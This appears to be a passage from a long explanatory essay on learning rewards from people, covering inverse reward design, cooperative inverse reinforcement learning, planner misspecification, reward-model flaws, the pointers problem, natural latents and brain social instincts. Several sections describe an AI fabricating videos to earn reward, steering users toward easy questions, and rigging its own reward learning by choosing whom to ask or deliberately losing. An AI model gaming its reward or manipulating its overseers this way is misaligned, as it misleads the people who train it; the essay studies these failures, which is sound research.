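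Averaging can also make an AI careful when the uncertainty points in one direction. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Armstrong describes a robot that loses 1 point for each turn it takes to reach a flag and 100 for running over a baby. Given only these penalties, it smashes vases on its way. Armstrong then has it learn that people value about one kind of object in six, at 10 points each, a tenth of the value of a baby. Its best route now loses 9 points for time and crushes two unknown objects, for an expected total of $-9 - 10 \times 2/6$, or about −12.3. If the robot notices that people keep raising their estimates and concludes that they value one kind in three, it takes a longer route and risks only one object. The robot takes this care without anyone labeling the vase, because every unknown object is either worthless or worth keeping.

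When candidates are exact opposites, this advantage disappears. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong writes the intended reward as $V + W$, where $V$ is the designers' best attempt and $W$ is its unknown error. If every possible error is as likely as its negative, the errors cancel and the AI maximises $V$. If the AI is also told that maximising $V$ would turn out worse than some default policy, the errors no longer cancel. But a reader observed that if $W$ could be almost anything, the AI can switch to a very different policy that also scores highly on $V$, and it learns little from this new information about how that policy would turn out.

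The dieter's behaviour fitted both a wish for health and its exact opposite, and an AI that averaged the two would do nothing. With scores from 0 to 1 and logarithmic returns, the AI would instead aim for exactly half of what the dieter wants, a compromise no closer to the intended reward than to its opposite.

GX-Chen and colleagues created such a conflict for a small language model that outputs whole numbers. One reward function favored answers in which every number had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favored answers in which every number had the opposite parity. A model trained on the average of the two rewards learned nothing. A model trained with their method produced both kinds of answer, so about half were right under either reward. This is useful when somebody can look at several answers and keep the good one, but not when an AI has to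 act once, such as when it decides whether to throw away the dieter's cake.

### Planning for the worst candidate

A more cautious AI could look at how each plan does under the candidate that likes it least, and choose the plan for which this worst result is best. This rule is called *maximin*. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) uses it because averaging ignores the uncertainty. If candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$ and gives plan $\tau$ a reward of $R_i(\tau)$, then

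$$\sum_i p_i R_i(\tau) = \bar R(\tau),$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean reward function. An AI that maximises the average therefore acts as if it were certain of $\bar R$.

An experiment with the video game Breakout shows why caution can help. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) tested a policy that never releases the ball, so play never starts. Learned rewards can give a small bonus for every moment that passes, and this policy scored well on average across the candidates. But its fifth-percentile score, the level it exceeds under 95 per cent of the candidates, was much worse than that of even a weak policy that earned about 2 points a game.

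But maximin is sensitive to changes that don't affect which policy is best under any single reward. Subtracting 100 from every score under $R_1$ leaves its best policy the same, but $R_1$ may then always give the lowest score, in which case the AI ignores $R_2$. Designers therefore need a common reference point, such as the baseline features that *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions. They can also minimise the largest regret, as in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best achievable score under the same candidate, so added constants cancel, but the scale of each reward still matters.

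Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, explain that the scale becomes a serious problem if the list contains every compatible reward, because the size of the rewards then has no upper limit and every policy's largest regret can be infinite. Researchers avoid this by allowing only rewards in a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, but Lazzati and Metelli note that the bias this introduces isn't clear. Averaging over the same range also makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen the data.

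Armstrong's main objection to maximin is that one hopeless candidate reward can determine what the agent does. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he argues that if something essential is already in a bad state, a maximin agent would give up almost any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of improving it. He thinks that any good reason for caution can be included in an average, as information about how bad each loss would be. A commenter replied with an example in which an enemy has laid landmines to catch a particular driver. The driver should plan for the worst arrangement because the enemy is trying to produce it. A search for plans that exploit flaws in the list of candidates could be more like this enemy than like chance, so Armstrong's objection doesn't rule out maximin in every case.

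GX-Chen and colleagues found that, when training a language model on mathematics problems, their method worked better than taking the minimum when some judges rewarded the wrong answer. Eight judges each rewarded one target answer, and only six, three or one of them had the right target, depending on the experiment. Taking the minimum was bound to work poorly because no answer can match two different targets, so every answer scores zero with at least one judge.

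Designers don't have to choose between the average and the worst case. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) connects them with the formula

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

in which a large $\beta$ gives nearly the average and a small $\beta$ nearly the worst case. Suppose two equally likely candidates give a plan 10 and 0, while another plan gets 4 under both. With $\beta = 20$ the disputed plan is worth about 4.4 and the AI chooses it. With $\beta = 1$ it is worth about 0.7, and the AI chooses the safe plan.

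### Who decides how fast returns diminish?

Armstrong defends diminishing returns as a fact about what people value. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both, and in his view we fear single-minded AIs partly because we know this. The claim is plausible, but it can't be learned from the videos. Labelling a happy person 1 and an unhappy one 0 doesn't show whether the millionth happy person matters as much as the first, so the designer has to specify the shape of the returns separately.

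People's choices could supply some of this information if they involved risk. The rewards $x$, $\sqrt{x}$ and $\log x$ rank certain outcomes in the same order but can rank gambles differently. Suppose the choice is between two happy people for certain and a coin flip between one and four. The flip is better under a linear reward, the options are equal under a logarithmic one, and the certain outcome is better under $-1/x$. An AI that imposes a curve on every candidate can therefore misrepresent the intended reward even when that reward is on the list.

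Hedging over the shape of the curve as well doesn't remove the difficulty. One reader of Armstrong's work suspected that an average over several curves would follow the one that flattens most slowly. With a trillion units of resources, $\sqrt{x}$ is a million while $\log x$ is about 28, so an equal mixture of the two behaves almost exactly like the square root, and an unlikely candidate still gets only a hundredth of a per cent of the resources. Rescaling the curves would change this, but someone would have to choose the scale.

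Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that an AI that hedged for ever, never resolving its uncertainty, would waste astronomical resources on things people might have valued but don't. Armstrong accepted that the uncertainty would never fully go away, but preferred a known loss to the likely failure of maximising the wrong reward. This loss is small if extra resources soon add little to what people value, since one per cent of a galaxy may then be nearly as good as all of it, but if value grows in proportion to resources, people lose 99 per cent of what they could have had. Dai also thought that people would need to be able to shut the AI down before it had used up too much, and that their safety would then depend mostly on this ability.

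## What can learning from people add, and what must be assumed first?

An AI that hedges between happy people and videos of happy people could instead ask its designers which they want. It might describe a video of a happy person who never existed and ask whether there should be more videos like it. A designer who meant happy people ($R_1$) would say no and one who meant videos ($R_2$) would say yes, so a single honest answer rules out one candidate.

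The answers to $k$ yes-or-no questions can form at most $2^k$ patterns, so they can distinguish at most $2^k$ candidates. Twenty answers could pick one reward out of about a million, but only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half. Most questions do much worse. Asking about another honest video removes nothing, because every candidate predicts the same answer. People also make slips. If someone gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, each reply is worth at most

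$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits},$$

so the AI would need about 38 answers instead of 20.

### Questions that remove nothing

Suppose that the AI shows people clips instead of describing situations, and that they see nothing else. They want other people to be happy, but they have to judge each scene $x$ from its video $v$. If they trust the footage, they approve of every smile, real or fabricated, and so would somebody who only wanted videos. Therefore

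$$\frac{P(\text{answers} \mid R_1)}{P(\text{answers} \mid R_2)} = 1,$$

and 10,000 answers leave the odds where they started. The engineer who checked an AI's code was in a similar position, since the AI could earn full reward by predicting the engineer's mistakes.

Designers could let people visit the room, or tell them which clips are fake. Describing the scene in words also works, but only if the AI already connects the phrase "a person who never existed" with the right feature of the world. Part of the grounding problem therefore remains, now in the question instead of the reward.

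Asking people questions also fails if the intended reward isn't among the candidates, and the AI may not notice. Suppose it has two candidates, both based only on pixels, and asks 100 questions. One candidate matches the person's answers 90 times and the other 80 times. If the AI assumes that people answer wrongly 10 per cent of the time, each extra match multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The ten extra matches favour the first candidate by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one, even though it is wrong in a tenth of cases. The AI expected ten mismatches from human error, so it has no reason to suspect that its list is incomplete. An AI that expected perfect answers would have rejected both candidates and discovered the problem.

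### A written reward as evidence

People provide information about what they want even when nobody asks them. A designer who writes a reward function has usually considered only some situations. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and the robot has to interpret the written reward in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

In its main example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets that the robot might meet lava. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she writes down for each type of terrain, $w$ the weights she really intends, and $\tilde\phi$ the average amount of each terrain that a robot following $\tilde w$ would cross in training. The method assumes that

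$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a better designer. In words, Alice is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour in training that is good by her real standards. Whether her real reward punishes lava makes no difference to behaviour on a map without any. The robot therefore gives both possibilities the same likelihood, even though the reward she wrote doesn't mention lava. If it plans for the worst candidate, it goes round.

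In simulations, lava covered 5 per cent of the new maps. The robot avoided it even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. It did worse when a classifier had already sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had more difficulty inferring both which rewards matched the training behaviour and how uncertain to be about them.

In the video example, the method keeps the AI from taking the written reward literally, but the AI still doesn't know which reward the designer meant. A designer who writes "1 for every video of a smile" and tests it only on genuine footage has given no evidence against $R_1$, so the AI should keep both candidates. A cautious AI would then avoid fabricating videos, but *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that the same caution would make a robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

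The prior also has to give some weight to a reward close to the intended one. If the robot represents terrain only by colour, for example, there may be no such reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption about the designer but lets the true reward come from a different set than the rewards the designer can write. This helps when people want something they can't express as a formula, though somebody still has to supply a prior over that set.

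### Demonstrations that are meant to teach

A robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning can infer that they want coffee. It should then help them get some, not start wanting coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this relationship as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number or list of numbers, $\theta$. The person knows both $\theta$ and the robot's prior over its possible values, while the robot starts with only the prior.

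The person has a reason to teach the robot, because its later actions affect the person's reward. In one example, the person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so staples are worth slightly more. A person who ignored the effect on the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 more staples, worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$. If the person made one of each instead, they would lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50.

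The person should teach in this way whenever doing so makes the total worth more. If the person makes two staples, there will be 92 staples in all, worth $92(1-\theta)$. If the person makes one of each, the total will be worth 51. These are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

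Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid, using 500 different rewards. In an expert demonstration, the person steered straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. In a demonstration designed to teach, the person steered to several good places, and the robot then did better by every measure. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games that also doesn't assume the person is rational. In the paper's larger problems, the person still taught and the robot still interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

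But the robot has to know how to interpret the person's choices. If the person chooses one paperclip and one staple to teach the robot, they want roughly equal numbers of each. If they make the same choice while ignoring the robot, they value the two exactly equally. The game also assumes that people know their own reward and that it doesn't change while they play.

### The planner behind every inference

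Answers, written rewards and demonstrations all enter the calculation in the same way. If $b$ is what the person did, then

$$P(R \mid b) \propto P(b \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The term $P(b \mid R)$ is the person's planner. In inverse reward design, it is the assumption that designers write rewards that work well in training, and for a direct question it may be the assumption that people answer honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can't infer the planner from behaviour alone, so it has to assume at least part of it.

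The assumption about how people's preferences lead to their behaviour will usually be somewhat wrong. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that a complete account of this link would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Whether learning from people works in practice therefore depends on how much error in the assumption the inference can tolerate.

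Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition. Let $g$ be the person's real planner, $f$ the one the learner assumes, and $R^*$ the person's reward. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward $R_h$ for which

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

Suppose we want $R_h$ to rank all policies in the same order as $R^*$, and that using $f$ would achieve this if $f$ described the person correctly. If the person actually behaves according to $g$ instead, $R_h$ is still guaranteed to give the right ranking exactly when $g(R) = f(t(R))$, where $t$ changes a reward only in ways that preserve the ranking. So the real person must behave just as the assumed kind of person would with a reward that ranks policies the same way.

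A learner can misjudge how noisy people's choices are and still rank policies correctly. If someone's choices are twice as noisy as the learner assumes, the learner will infer rewards half their true size, and halving every reward doesn't change which policies are better. The error could still matter if an AI adds several people's rewards together, because the AI would give noisier people too little weight.

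### Small errors with large effects

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) allow the learned reward to be slightly wrong. They measure the error from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Most of their results are still discouraging.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can hide what a person prefers. Suppose a noisily rational person gets 0.001 more reward from fruit than from cake. With $\beta = 1$, they choose fruit 50.025 per cent of the time, compared with 49.975 per cent if they had the opposite preference. It would take millions of observations to tell the two apart, and a tiny flaw in the planner could hide the difference. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous planner has this weakness if the set of possible rewards is broad enough. The result is less serious than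 it sounds because their measure rescales all rewards to the same size. Someone who barely cares whether they get fruit or cake loses little, in their own terms, if the AI gets the preference backwards.

A wrong discount factor is more troubling. However small the mistake, the error in the learned reward can reach 0.5, which they consider very large. To see how, return to the world of A and B, where a person gets 1 for each step that ends in B. Their discount factor is 0.90, so they go to B and stay there. A learner that believes the factor is 0.91 could settle on this reward:

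| Step | Intended reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | −909 |
| B to B | 1 | 91 |
| B to A | 0 | 1,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.91, the learned reward explains the behaviour perfectly. Entering B and staying is worth about 11. For someone already in B, staying is worth about 1,011, compared with 1,010 for leaving and coming straight back. At the person's real discount factor, entering B and staying is worth −90. For someone already in B, staying is worth 910 and leaving for good is worth 1,000. A robot that planned with this reward and the real discount factor would leave B and never return.

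The same thing happens if the learner is wrong about the odds of any outcome, as with the joke that worked on 90 per cent of listeners in training and 80 per cent afterwards. Such mistakes are plausible, since published estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely.

Learners can also be wrong about which options a person had. An AI might conclude that a demonstrator disapproves of editing the camera feed when the demonstrator had no access to it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic.

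These theorems are worst-case results. A learner that prefers small numbers would probably never choose the reward in the table. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid some of the problem by excluding such rewards in advance, but point out that the designers would have to be sure not to exclude the true one.

### Simulated people with known biases

Experiments give some idea of what happens in less extreme cases. They are hard to run on real people because nobody has an independent record of a person's rewards to compare with the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated people with particular biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In their simplest test, the learner had to identify which of 64 possible rewards a simulated person had from that person's behaviour in small, randomly generated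 worlds.

A learner that wrongly modelled a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The learner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

With the right planner, bias was often an advantage. Every type of bias except one based on loss aversion had some setting at which people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational people did. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, where identifying the right one takes two bits:

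| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Information about the reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 1 bit |
| 5 | About 0.8 bits |
| 7 | Less than 0.01 bits |

The most far-sighted driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged, unless they cared enough about speed. In that case they left the road to overtake, and this mistake revealed that they valued speed.

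The learner could benefit from an imperfect planner. It often did better when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, than when it assumed noisy rationality. This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem, in which any error in the discount factor can ruin the result. The results probably differ because Chan and colleagues' learner had only 64 rewards to choose from, each with a few moderate values, so it could never pick a penalty as large as 909 for entering B. The short list was extra specification that protected the learner from mistakes in the planner.

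### Learning the biases from data

Since people's biases are hard to write down, a learner could try to infer them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) begins with a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or never wanted to finish on time. If it attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that they can write it again.

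The researchers trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that this couldn't work without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They tried two ways of narrowing down the planner. In one, they gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In the other, they gave it none, but started the network as a near-perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

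They tested the method on 12 kinds of simulated people in small grids. Each score below is the share of the maximum possible reward that a robot would earn by acting on what it had learned.

| Assumption about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown planner, with known rewards in most tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, starting close to perfect | 86.4% |
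| Unknown planner, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The learner without a starting assumption learned almost nothing about what people wanted, yet it predicted their actions very well. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the actions of people who planned perfectly, compared with 63.6 per cent for the learner that started by assuming people plan almost perfectly. A designer who chose the method with the better predictions would therefore have chosen the one that inferred a useless reward.

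Learning the planner also lowered scores. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm with the right assumption scored 98.1 per cent, while the two successful methods for learning the planner scored about 87 and 88 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, at least until neural networks became better at planning. Their most successful method also needs thousands of tasks in which somebody already knows what the person wants. For real people, that knowledge would have to come from another assumption about how they behave.

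### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from comparisons. People, or another AI, choose the better of two answers to the same question, and a network called a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The assumed planner is typically the formula for noisy comparisons, in which the chance of choosing an answer depends on the difference between the two scores. If an AI makes the choices, the formula describes that AI's judgement, and the developers need a further reason to believe that this judgement agrees with people's.

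The comparisons depend only on the difference in reward between answers to the same question, so they don't show how answers to one question compare with answers to another. Suppose one reward model scores two answers to an easy question 3 and 2, and another scores them 103 and 102. Both models score two answers to a hard question 3 and 2. They predict every comparison equally well and favor the same answer to each question. But if a language model can influence what its users ask next, the second reward model strongly rewards it for steering them towards easy questions.

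Reward models can also agree on almost everything and still recommend different answers. Imagine two models that fit the same comparisons, each of which gives a far too high score to one answer in 1,000, though never to the same answer. They agree on 99.8 per cent of answers, and a check of 100 random answers would reveal no disagreement about 82 per cent of the time. Now let each model choose its favourite from 1,000 random answers. The chance that at least one of them has an overrated answer to choose is

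$$1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 0.86,$$

so they pick different favourites about 86 per cent of the time. The more answers a system searches through, the more its choice depends on flaws that the comparisons were unlikely to expose. Fluri, Lang and colleagues drew a general conclusion of this kind in the subtitle of a 2024 paper that Skalse co-wrote, "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret".

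### An agent that chooses whom to ask

An AI that learns its reward while trying to maximise it may have an incentive to learn some rewards rather than others, since some are easier to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. The child asks only one parent and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor brings 1.

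The learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the child's actions only reveal a reward that the world has already settled. Let $\mu$ be a possible state of the world, including what each parent would say, and $h$ the history of what the child has done and heard. Then there must be fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

A weaker condition is that no action changes the reward function the child expects to end up with, on average. A process that meets this condition is *unriggable*, and one that doesn't is *riggable*. The same rule, "do what the parent says", can be any of these, depending on what the child believes:

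| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

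In the last case the child learns nothing by asking, and chooses a career by choosing a parent. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the reward for either career by 1, because asking her would still give 9, while asking the father would give 1. Yet for either career, asking the father would have been better. In the middle case the choice of parent can't make either career more likely on average, but it still decides the career when the parents disagree.

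Armstrong and colleagues show that even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, the agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

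They also trained agents in a small grid with a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer was taken as correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Until it asked, it treated each career as equally likely, so it took the money and expected a reward of 4.9. Judged by the mother's answer, its reward was −0.1. When the agent didn't know what either parent would say, it asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but received 2.45 on average, while an agent that asked the mother received 5.0.

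An AI that asks people about happiness would have a similar incentive if videos were easier to produce than happy people. It could look for someone likely to approve of videos, or avoid asking at all.

Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent should learn what people would have told it under some fixed policy. For example, designers could tell it to maximise the reward they would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what the designers would have written, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

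To prevent an agent from manipulating how it learns its reward, people have to settle much more in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that lets people change the reward while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to correct their mistakes later have to accept some risk of manipulation. Defining an uninfluenceable process may also require solving the symbol grounding problem. If the agent's reward depends on what it would hear when "asking a parent", somebody has to specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

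## If a learner already has the right concept, is its reward attached to it?

If an AI already has the concept of a parent, its designers can tell it to ask a parent without defining the term. A system trained on most of what people have written, and on millions of hours of video, may well have one internal state that responds to happy people and another that responds to footage of happy people. The learner can then represent the intended reward, but training can still attach the reward to the wrong state.

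A small calculation shows how. Suppose a reward model has two internal features. The first, $z_1$, is 1 when a person is happy, and the second, $z_2$, is 3 when a video shows a happy person. Otherwise they are 0. The model's reward is $w_1z_1 + w_2z_2$, and the designers train the two weights on honest videos with labels of 1 or 0. Any weights with

$$w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$$

fit every label. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, raises each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so it stops at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. A happy person off camera then earns 0.1, and a fabricated video earns 0.9. The model distinguishes the two perfectly, but most of the reward went to the video because that feature happened to use larger numbers.

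### The pointers problem

In that example we could read off which feature stood for what. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that finding the right feature is the hardest part. People don't value the light that reaches their eyes. They value trees, friends and other people's happiness, which their brains infer from that light. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. If $Z$ stands for the latent variables in a person's model of the world, $M$, then the person chooses the action $a$ that maximises

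$$\mathbb{E}_M[u(Z) \mid a],$$

where $u$ is what the person values. An AI built to serve $u$ has to work out what in its own model, or in the world, corresponds to $Z$. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because from the inside a latent variable feels like a pointer to something real.

Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In a few other worlds, the pictures include press photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI could conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

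Having people rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures would help only if they could predict what each action would do. Some actions might not fit their concepts, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted anyone's concepts a few centuries ago. Behaviour also doesn't reveal everything people value. Most of us would like strangers we will never meet or affect to be happy, but none of our choices depends on it.

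Some latent variables don't correspond to anything. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe they are. An AI that plans with this person's model of the world will act on false beliefs, but a better model won't contain any ghosts. Wentworth doesn't think every concept is like this. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tells you something about the others, so even an alien would have reason to notice them.

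### When a concept carries over

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a formal version of the remark about trees. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each model two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the first 500 rolls of a die and the next 500. Their models make the same predictions about these observations but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. The theorem addresses when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

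Both latents must satisfy *mediation*, which means that they explain everything the two observables have in common:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The bias of the die does this, because once you know the bias, the first 500 rolls tell you nothing more about the next 500. Alice's latent must also satisfy *redundancy*, which means that each observable is enough to work it out:

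$$\Lambda_A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Either set of 500 rolls gives a good estimate of the bias, so the die approximately meets this condition too. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, $X_1$ and $X_2$ both reveal it, so it must be a function of Bob's latent, which accounts for everything they share. Conversely, Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so the guarantee requires Alice's latent to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

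The theorem also covers approximate cases. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly and each observable leaves at most $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most $2\varepsilon$. Suppose Alice is a person, Bob is an AI, and Alice's latent is whether Carol is happy. The observables are Carol's face and voice. If each is right 99 per cent of the time, and happiness and unhappiness are equally common, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.08 bits and the AI's latent must contain nearly all of Alice's concept. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.47. The theorem then allows 0.94 bits of uncertainty about a one-bit concept, so it guarantees almost nothing, though the AI might still have the concept.

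Hidden things are the least likely to be natural latents. A person's private misery, or a genocide that the government has concealed, may leave clear traces in only one place, so it can't be inferred from a second observable. Natural latents don't always exist, and when they do, they may not include what people care about most.

The choice of observables also matters. Suppose $X_1$ is the scene in a room and $X_2$ is honest footage of it. "There is a happy person in the room" and "there is a happy person in the footage" are then the same latent, because each determines the other. The theorem guarantees translation only for the distribution on which Alice and Bob agree, so it doesn't determine which of the two Bob's latent will track once somebody fabricates a video. Somebody would have to exclude the footage by choosing faces and voices in the room as the observables.

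Even if the learner's concept perfectly matches the intended one, the match doesn't determine the reward. A latent that is 1 for happy people is exactly as natural as one that is 1 for unhappy people, because each can be computed from the other. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that agents who share natural latents still have to discover which words refer to which latents.

### How the brain might attach drives to concepts

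Human brains often seem to attach innate drives to learned concepts. For example, insults upset people, even though understanding one may require knowing a language that didn't exist a thousand years ago, or knowing who is related to whom. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute examines how the brain does this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. A Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts with random settings and learns everything within a lifetime. A Steering Subsystem, made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows instructions in the genes and supplies the innate drives, much as a reward function does. The Learning Subsystem's knowledge consists of unlabeled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", and the genes can't specify in advance which pattern will come to stand for an insult.

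The online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains the first steps of a possible solution with spiders. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to small skittering shapes and makes the person jittery. It also responds to centipedes, and it misses a spider that keeps still. A second circuit, the *short-term predictor*, receives the activity of the learned concepts, $c$, and learns to predict the detector's signal, $d$. In the notation of machine learning, its settings $w$ change according to

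$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(d - f_w(c)\big)\,\nabla_w f_w(c),$$

where $f_w(c)$ is the prediction and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The prediction can then set off the jitters by itself. That is why the words "there's a spider behind you" are alarming even when the detector has nothing to respond to.

A predictor like this could easily learn the wrong association. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. The concept active at that moment is Taylor Swift, so the predictor would learn to respond to her. In Byrnes's account, the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider. The learning rate stays at zero during the daydream and rises once the person attends to what they see.

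Reacting to other people's feelings takes one more step. Innate detectors for faces, voices and the like train a predictor that signals "thinking of another person". Byrnes suggests that this signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations. Any feeling the cortex represents then is probably the other person's, and the Steering Subsystem can react to it as such. This would produce a drive that depends on how somebody else feels, although no gene contains a description of that feeling.

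This mechanism needs a lot of extra specification. The genes supply the crude detectors, the connections from predictors to reactions, and the rules for when to learn. The surroundings supply the rest, because the detectors must usually respond to real people while the predictors are learning. Newly hatched geese, for example, normally attach to their mother, but they will follow a boot or a box if that is what they see at the critical time. Nor does anything in the equation make a predictor learn "spider" rather than "whatever sets off the spider detector". A predictor that fitted its training signal perfectly would copy the detector's mistakes, just as an AI can copy its evaluator's mistakes.

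Some parts of this account are much better supported than others. Byrnes draws on research into innate visual processing in the brainstem and learning in the amygdala, and considers the detectors and predictors "rock-solid", though he isn't certain which of two neighbouring brainstem areas does the visual processing. He takes it as a premise that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, and without that premise there would be less of a puzzle. He can only guess where the "thinking of another person" signal is, and proposes to look for it by tracing where an innate face detector sends its output. The account of attention and learning rates is newer and lacks the details of the brain chemistry. Byrnes calls the particular social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best".

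The brain is therefore good evidence that a reward can attach to a learned concept, but weaker evidence about how it does so. It is also an imperfect model for designers to copy because, in Byrnes's account, the same circuit that makes us feel compassion for people we like makes us feel spite towards people we hate.

### Are a language model's vectors about anything?

Language models learn from text and have no built-in spider detectors. They turn each word or piece of a word into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and adjust the numbers to predict what comes next. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what connects these vectors to the world, and call this the *vector grounding problem*.

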